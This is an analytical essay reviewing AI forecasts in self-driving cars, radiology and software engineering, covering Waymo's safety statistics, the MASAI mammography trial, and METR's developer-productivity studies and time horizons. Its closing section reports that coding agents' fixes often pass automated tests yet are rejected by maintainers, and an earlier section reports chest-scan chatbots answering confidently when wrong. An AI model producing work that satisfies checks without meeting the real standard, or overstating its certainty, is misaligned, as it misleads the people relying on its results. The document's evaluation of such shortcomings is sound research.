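Even if engineers reach the last nine, they have to show that they have reached it. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, how much test driving this would need. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that people drove in the United States. If a car has a death rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n. For 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, it must go so far without a death that a car with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same:

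n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

Human drivers would average three deaths over the required distance of about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Between 2009 and 2015, Google's fleet drove 1.3 million miles autonomously, or about 0.5% of the requirement. It was in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries and none of which caused a death.

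The 275 million miles are a minimum because that distance is enough only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that they are 20% safer than people.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
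| The true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the last row also require the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if the cars really are 20% better. With 100 cars, the test for deaths would take about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove a car is safe before release just by driving it. They recommended simulation and other methods, and thought pilot services might be an essential step before wide use.

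Waymo took roughly that route, carrying passengers in a small area years before it had driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles by October 2026. That is more than the 275 million required with no deaths, but in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another of them. Waymo was not at fault, but the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. The national rate also includes rural roads, snow and motorcycles, while Waymo drives mostly on city streets in warm places.

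Injuries are more common than deaths, so there is better evidence about them. In a 2025 study, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Detecting a difference that large takes far fewer miles than detecting a 20% improvement. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it must file the underlying crash reports with the federal government.

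California's figures are harder to compare with human driving. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 201 Waymo collisions there in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data. Human drivers report 1.9 crashes per million miles, but the California regulator counts any contact, however slight, and people don't report most scrapes.

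### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Waymo operated in 15 US cities in November 2026 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Its newest openings include San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where anyone has been able to hail a car since October 14 (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

Growth in rides has been less steady. Alphabet reported 500,000 paid rides a week with its first-quarter results and repeated the figure on July 22, which FutureSearch takes as a sign of a flat quarter. In California, which has roughly three-quarters of Waymo's rides, daily rides fell almost 5% between April and June, from 47,205 to 44,964. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that Waymo had stopped using freeways in May after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. Freeway rides began to return at the end of July. By Hubbard's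 figures, July and August were weak, but September set a California record of about 357,000 rides a week, 50% more than a year earlier.

One of Waymo's co-chief executives had set a target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In late November, FutureSearch expected about 650,000.

Remote staff still help the cars, but data filed in California suggest that they step in much less often than every few miles, a common belief that Brooks passed on. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in the third quarter at which the remote team helped a car, about four for every 100 rides or one per 206 miles. Including help given to moving cars would raise the total. The staff usually answer a question or tell the car where to go, rather than steer it, and the car then drives there by itself.

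Staff can provide help at that rate as long as the cars don't all need it at once. On December 20, 2025, a power outage darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests that the staff fell behind. Brooks describes intersections blocked by waiting Waymos. The company paused its service and said it would update the cars to act more decisively in an outage.

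The freeway problem returned in November 2026. On November 5, three Waymos drove into a construction zone on Highway 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic on a highway in the city. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". There were no injuries or crashes in the construction zone. On the day of the ban, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places that had them. California will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that it has fixed the fault. FutureSearch's central estimate is that paid freeway rides will return to the state in May 2027.

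Tesla is much further behind. FutureSearch puts its fleet without safety monitors at 25 cars across Austin, Dallas and Houston. Reuters' *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reported in July that Tesla's rides without a monitor totaled 380,000 miles, while Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March. Musk had promoted Tesla's system as one that would work anywhere without Waymo's city-by-city preparation, but on the July earnings call Tesla's executives discussed the details of preparing individual cities.

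### What caused the delays

Up to 2020 the main obstacle was technical. Arizona already allowed cars without drivers, and Alphabet had plenty of money, so neither the law nor the cost explains why people in Phoenix couldn't hail a driverless car in 2016. The remaining technical faults involve unusual situations. Besides construction zones, FutureSearch lists cars that drove into floodwater and cars that passed stopped school buses. Waymo recalled its software over the buses in December 2025, but violations continued into 2026, and in November the federal road safety agency opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. A regulator imposed the November freeway ban, but the cause was technical, and Waymo had voluntarily stopped freeway rides for the same reason in May.

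Regulation also caused some delay. Waymo's Ojai is a rare case in which that delay can be measured, because the company was ready to charge for rides in two states at about the same time. Arizona does not require approval of fares, and paid rides began in Phoenix on July 29. California's regulator approved the car on August 14, and it was open to all riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles from August 20, about three weeks later than in Phoenix. Waymo had aimed to start a driverless service in London in 2026, but Britain did not accept the first applications for pilot services until May, and FutureSearch now expects paid driverless rides there in early 2028.

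According to Reuters, Tesla vice president Lars Moravy told analysts that regulation differs from city to city. Those differences can't explain why Tesla is so far behind Waymo, which has to deal with the same American cities.

Cost is now a bigger constraint than it was in 2020. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, had revenue of $372 million and a loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The division includes other businesses, and much of the spending goes into development and expansion, so the loss doesn't show that each ride loses money. But Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger that quarter, up from 41.1% in the previous one. Each of its current Jaguars costs $150,000 to $200,000, including sensors and computers.

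The Ojai should be cheaper. FutureSearch calculates that it could pay for itself in three or four months, compared with a year for a $125,000 robotaxi. That seems too optimistic, because the calculation uses the $32,000 price of the bare vehicle and leaves out the cost of the self-driving equipment.

### Whether the problem is solved

FutureSearch argues that Waymo has proven its technology with 200 million miles without a safety driver and more than 20 million paid rides, and that its remaining problems are industrial, such as supplying enough cars and keeping regulators on its side. But FutureSearch also lists fixing the behavior behind three recalls, which seems to be a technology problem. The forecast's author worked at Waymo in 2019 and 2020.

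Karpathy told Patel that self-driving is "not even near done", because he said the term should mean self-driving at scale, when people no longer need a driver's license. He thinks companies that use remote staff have partly moved the driver out of sight rather than removed the driver. He admitted that he didn't know how Waymo's system works. He expected Tesla's approach to scale better than Waymo's, but a year later there is no sign that it has.

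The two views mostly concern different dates. Waymo's cars are in dependable use on city streets in parts of 15 cities, with no one in the car ready to take over, but not on freeways. Wide use is much further away, because Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year and cover Waymo's lifetime total of 300 million miles in less than an hour.

Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. The state accounts for three-quarters of Waymo's rides. If it also accounts for three-quarters of its miles, the company drives about 180 million miles a year, or 0.006% of the national total. Waymo's California mileage has been nearly doubling every year. If its total mileage grew at that rate, it would reach a tenth of all US driving in about 11 years. At 50% a year, which was the year-over-year growth in rides in September, it would take about 18 years.

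## Radiology

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton had helped found deep learning, in which a program made of many layers of simple units, called a neural network, learns a task from examples. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get a lot more experience. According to *Is the Singularity Near?*, which gives the fullest wording, he then added, "It might be ten years", which retellings often leave out.

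Hinton predicted that AI would take over the reading of images and said people should stop training radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates the prediction from the advice. Hinton was an expert on what neural networks could learn, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans doctors order and who pays for them.

### From one disease to a full report

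In November 2017, researchers at Stanford University presented CheXNet, a neural network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. On 420 test images, it detected pneumonia slightly better than the average of four radiologists. In January 2020, a team led by Google reported a system that beat six American radiologists at finding breast cancer in 500 mammograms. In tests on these two diseases, Hinton's prediction came true within little more than three years. At least the Stanford test favored the machine, because the radiologists saw only a single frontal view and no patient history.

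A radiologist's report has to cover whatever is in the scan. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa, who points out that most AI tools look for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

Running all the tools on every scan also produces many false alarms. If 30 tools each raise a false alarm on 2% of healthy patients, independently of one another, 45% of healthy patients (1 − 0.98^30) get at least one, and someone has to check each alarm. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, a former president of the Radiological Society of North America, says tools that detect findings or rank scans by urgency can slow radiologists down, because radiologists have to work out which detections are false.

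Newer products cover more of the scan. In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared software that uses one large network to locate several kinds of chest abnormality (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026). Aidoc, an Israeli company, is developing software to draft chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026). The FDA gave it "breakthrough" status in June, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. A rival product received the same status in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

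### Why accuracy falls at another hospital

A neural network learns whatever features of its training images predict the right answer, including some that have nothing to do with disease. Hospitals use different scanners and image settings, and they often X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A network can detect these differences in the images and rely on them instead of signs of disease.

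In 2018, John Zech and colleagues showed that a network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from some hospitals can do worse on X-rays from another. They trained the network on images from Mount Sinai in New York, where 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. On new images from the same two places, it ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On images from Indiana University, which had supplied no training images, the figure fell to 82%. Another network could tell which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every National Institutes of Health image, without looking for pneumonia, would have scored 86% on the images from those two places.

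A tool that works equally well everywhere can seem much worse at a hospital where the disease is rare. Suppose it catches 95% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 95% of other patients. If 34% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, 91% of the tool's alarms will be correct, but if 1% have it, only 16% will be. Radiologists at the second hospital will soon learn to ignore the tool.

### The Swedish mammography trial

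The best evidence of dependable use comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's public breast screening program. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one read the rest.

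The trial's main measure was interval cancers, cancers that screening misses and doctors then diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last round. The detection figures in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
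| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the trial, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, from two readings per mammogram to about 1.1. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal of showing that AI did not raise the rate by 20% or more, but it did not show that AI reduced the rate.

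Screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and others might never have done harm. The European panel counters the second possibility by noting that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, the kind doctors want to find early.

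A study on old images had suggested a larger benefit. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on earlier mammograms from 429 women who later had interval cancers. In 19% of cases, the system correctly located the cancer and radiologists looking again could also see at least minimal signs of it. In practice, a radiologist has to believe the warning and call the woman back, so a trial is likely to show a smaller benefit than a test of this kind.

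Results from ordinary clinics are consistent with those of MASAI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered more than 460,000 women in Germany and reported that radiologists found about 18% more cancers when they used AI. The radiologists chose when to use it, which makes the comparison weaker than a randomized one.

In Sweden, AI can dependably replace most second readings of mammograms, though a radiologist still looked at every mammogram in the trial. American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so their hospitals have no second reading for AI to replace.

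### General-purpose models

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also read scans, and they aren't limited to a fixed list of findings. Researchers at Ashoka University in India test them on hard cases. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported that radiologists diagnosed 83% of 50 cases correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51% (Singh, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

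The team's second test, in 2026, had 200 cases and 16 models. Gemini 3 Pro was by then almost as accurate as the radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. But the test also asked for a confidence rating with each answer. A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists got 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got 758. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. A hospital can't leave a system unattended if it gives no warning when it is likely to be wrong.

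*ABRA* (2026) tested whether models could use a radiologist's image viewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed every marking task when given the correct findings, but only 2% when it had to find the abnormalities itself. The models had trouble interpreting the images, even though they could operate the software easily. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found large gains over GPT-4o, but concluded that general models can't yet replace specialized systems for mammography.

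Some comparisons are unfair to general-purpose models. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), by a company that sells radiology AI, compared the company's model against GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and Claude Opus 4.7 limited to answers of about 75 words.

Hinton's prediction about reading scans therefore came true within five years only for some single diseases in tests, not for radiology as a whole. For the whole field, the waiting-time ratio is at least 2 when measured against his five-year date. His ten-year date, which has only just passed, was nearly right on accuracy alone. The remaining gap may be smaller now, because Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since the 2026 test.

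### Why demand for radiologists rose

The advice held up much worse than the prediction. The United States had roughly 37,500 radiologists in 2023. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an economist who said the number had grown by about 10% in ten years. Average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025, and there were 7,469 open job postings in May 2026. Training programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, according to Mousa. *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business) reports that the Mayo Clinic's main campus, in Minnesota, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016.

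The FDA had authorized about 60 AI devices by the end of 2016. By September 2026 it had authorized 1,614, including 1,230 for radiology, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). None of them used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

The tools did not replace radiologists partly because reading images takes up only about a third of their working time. A 2013 observational study in Vancouver measured it at 36%. Radiologists spend the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and, in some cases, performing procedures. A tool that halved reading time would save them 18% of the day. The study is small and old. Radiologists at companies that read scans remotely surely spend far more of their time on images, so AI could affect their jobs much sooner.

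Faster reading can also increase the number of scans. If AI cuts the time a radiologist needs for each scan by 20%, total work falls only if the number of scans rises by less than 25%. It could easily rise by more. When results come back in an hour rather than a week, a doctor has more reason to order a scan in a doubtful case. Patients are also already waiting. A radiology trainee wrote in The New Republic in October 2024 that some centers had months-long backlogs.

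Radiologists' case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the increase to AI that makes scans cheaper and faster. The evidence for this is weak, because an aging population and wider health insurance coverage would have increased scanning anyway, and Langlotz's complaint suggests that many of the tools saved radiologists no time. Extra demand for scans created by AI is a good reason to expect fewer job losses in future, but it probably explains little of the growth so far.

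### Liability, payment and approval

Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. An American hospital that let software issue reports without a physician would lose those payments. It is also unsettled who would be responsible if the software missed a diagnosis. Mousa adds that malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis, because one faulty program can harm many patients at once.

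Insurance payment also affects which tools spread. A market report described in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) found that the tools in wide use are the ones insurers pay for. It also found that hospitals short of radiologists buy AI to get through more scans rather than to replace staff.

FDA approval seems to have been a smaller obstacle. Of the 1,614 authorized AI devices, 1,553 went through a process that covers products similar to ones already on sale and does not require new clinical trials. Makers may need a new approval when they retrain a model, though a December 2022 law lets the FDA clear some planned changes in advance.

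The first delay was technical, because by 2021 nobody had built a system that could write a full report, although none of these rules prevented it. The rules matter more as the systems improve, and Europe now offers a comparison. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, says that the German company Vara received similar certification for normal mammograms in September 2026, valid in 32 countries. If American rules are now the main obstacle, unsupervised reading should spread much faster in Europe than in the United States over the next few years.

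### Hinton's revision

In 2023 Hinton predicted that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, according to The New Republic. That would be between 2033 and 2038, 17 to 22 years after his original forecast. In May 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together, with AI making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient".

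The defense is fair for reading images. Models have improved quickly, and MASAI shows that a radiologist with AI can find more cancers than two radiologists without it. But Hinton's 2025 version is closer to what his critics were already saying in 2016. That November, Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital told radiologists that AI would augment their profession rather than make it obsolete (RSNA, *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology*, 2016). Dreyer gave no date, so we can't measure how many years off the forecast was, but it describes the past decade better than Hinton's.

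The defense doesn't work for the advice to stop training radiologists, because that advice depends on getting the date right. An American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, no new class would have finished from 2022 on, and by 2026 the country would have missed five classes. Each class has a little over 1,000 people, so the country would have lost more than 5,000 radiologists, or about one in seven.

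## Software engineering

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted a much shorter timeline for software than Hinton had for radiology. On March 10, 2025, he described a world in which AI writes 90% of the code and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He was more cautious about the next step, saying that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code. He expected programmers to keep deciding what an app should do, how its parts fit together and whether the design is secure.

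The deadline for Amodei's prediction fell between June and September 2025. He didn't say whose code he meant or whether to count scripts that someone runs once and deletes, and whether the prediction came true depends on both.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the forecast in October 2025 against Anthropic's own code, the scope most favorable to it. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged, or accepted into its shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. If every useful script were counted, AI's share across the company would be closer to 90% than 50%. Amodei had by then told an interviewer that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams, "not uniformly".

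The share of code written with AI was lower outside Anthropic. The MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* cites a third-quarter 2025 survey of 1,129 senior developers. Nearly half said AI helped with 10% to 50% of their code, with an average of 23.5%.

At Anthropic, AI probably passed 90% of the code that people would otherwise write by hand around May 2026, about 14 months after the forecast. Against the six-month limit, that gives a waiting-time ratio of a little over 2. In January 2026 the head of the company's coding tool, Claude Code, said he hadn't written any code himself for more than two months (Nolan 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of all the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits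 before February 2025. That figure is conservative because other automatic tools wrote some of the rest.

Estimates of how much the software industry uses AI in late 2026 depend on what is counted. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded roughly a billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, according to Anthropic. If people made no more commits by hand than in 2025, AI or other automatic tools made at least 93% of the mid-2026 commits. But a commit can be a single line in a hobby project that nobody runs, so commit counts are weak evidence of how much AI contributes to the code that banks and hospitals depend on.

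The share of lines of code written by AI is also an odd thing to forecast, because it measures how widely people use a tool, and they can use it for every line while checking and correcting all of them. Patel pointed out in his interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that compilers, which turn a programmer's instructions into machine code, already write all software in some sense. Amodei agreed that 90% of lines was "a very weak criterion" and far from 90% of a software engineer's tasks.

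### A trial with experienced developers

During the same months, METR was measuring whether AI made programmers faster. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on open-source projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

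Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was allowed, the developers could use any AI tool or none, but they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for. They worked on 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

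METR also asked economists and machine learning experts to predict the result. The experts had a detailed description of the study and could earn up to $50 for an accurate guess.

| | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
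| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

Everyone estimated that AI would speed up the developers' work, but it slowed them down. The developers' second estimate is the most troubling, because they had just done about 15 tasks each, roughly half of them with AI, and still believed that it had saved them time.

The slowdown is less certain than that mistake. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, which barely excludes zero, and the sample was only 16 people. These developers also had unusually little to gain from AI, because they knew their code very well and their projects had strict standards that are hard to explain to a model. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would fail in this one.

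### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR started a larger study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI changed task time by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. METR still thought that AI was probably helping more than it had in early 2025, but that its estimates of how much were unreliable.

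Developers had come to like the tools too much to give them up, which caused problems for the study. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving out of a study even one task on which AI saves a lot of time can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, on which AI saves 10%, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and about 18 with it, a saving of 52%. If the developer withholds the tenth task from the study, the measured saving is only 10%.

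Other problems made the data even harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people who would otherwise have agreed to work without AI. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, and couldn't say how long either task had taken.

In a survey published in May 2026, METR then asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the speed of their work and, separately, its value. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a tenth of the time, but this adds little value if the dashboard hardly matters to the project. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded.

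METR had several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

The survey's answers about the past are another reason for doubt. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the trial was measuring a slowdown. Developers in the trial wrongly believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, but the same illusion could explain both estimates.

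METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November 2026 in which everyone got AI, so nobody had a reason to refuse to take part. People were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The gain over working without AI is presumably larger, since both groups used it. But a program's running time is easy to measure, and AI does best on tasks whose results are easy to measure.

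### What eight times as much code is worth

*Uplift* is how much faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. Anthropic's records provide a different way to estimate it. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the number could mean for researchers, in an analysis with which some colleagues disagree. Research needs code and other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. In a standard economic model, total output is:

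output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. If β is 0.5 and AI helps only with code, then eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

How easily code can replace other work has surprisingly little effect on the gain in researchers' total output. If code is a poor substitute, researchers soon have all the code they can use and turn to other things. To still merge eight times as much code, they must be producing 23 times as much per hour, and the time this frees up raises their total output by a factor of 2.75. If code is a good substitute, they spend 83% of their time on it and produce only 4.8 times as much per hour, and their total output rises by a factor of 2.9.

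Code quality matters more. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, even though they took longer. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by a factor of 1.83, a rough central estimate from that trial, the true increase in code is about 4.4 times. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code the most, which gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. His overall estimate is about 2.5.

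An uplift of 2.5 for researchers doesn't make AI progress 2.5 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites one estimate that an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research and development by a factor of about 1.8. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later concluded that AI might be speeding up AI progress at the company by a factor of two.

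OpenAI's public code shows a similar rise. Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, contributors merged more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2% a year earlier and about 1% at the end of 2025. Code per engineer at Anthropic also jumped around the same time, from 2.5 times its old level in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

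Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less. For a typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizons are meant to show what an AI agent can finish by itself, whereas uplift is about people working with AI. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, showing the agent's chance of success at each task length, and reads the horizons off it.

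The curve has a simple form. If t is the length of a task and h is the 50% horizon, then:

chance of success ÷ chance of failure = (h ÷ t)^β

In this formula, β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 80%, success is four times as likely as failure, so METR (2026) calculates the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a β of 1, it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, but the curve tends to be flatter. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. That implies a β of about 0.8. If the formula held all the way to 99%, GPT-5 would succeed that often only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

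An agent that succeeds on half of tasks of a given length may still be reliable on some of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* looks at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the agent handles consistently can rely on it for much longer jobs than its 80% horizon suggests.

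The horizons have since become too long for METR to measure well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its enlarged set took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an uncertainty interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model's 80% horizon was only about an hour. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

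Two later analyses support the trend more than the exact values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a plausible error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of two minutes and of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

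The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR also compares the agents with people who are new to the project. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

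### Code that passes the tests

Automatic scoring makes programming agents look more dependable than they are. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a real bug report and the code of an open-source project. The model passes if its fix makes the project's tests succeed. Scores rose from low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years. But *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, rejected half of the fixes that had passed. The rejected fixes were poorly written or broke the project's conventions. At that rate, a model that passes on 80% of the bug reports would produce an acceptable fix for only 40% of them.

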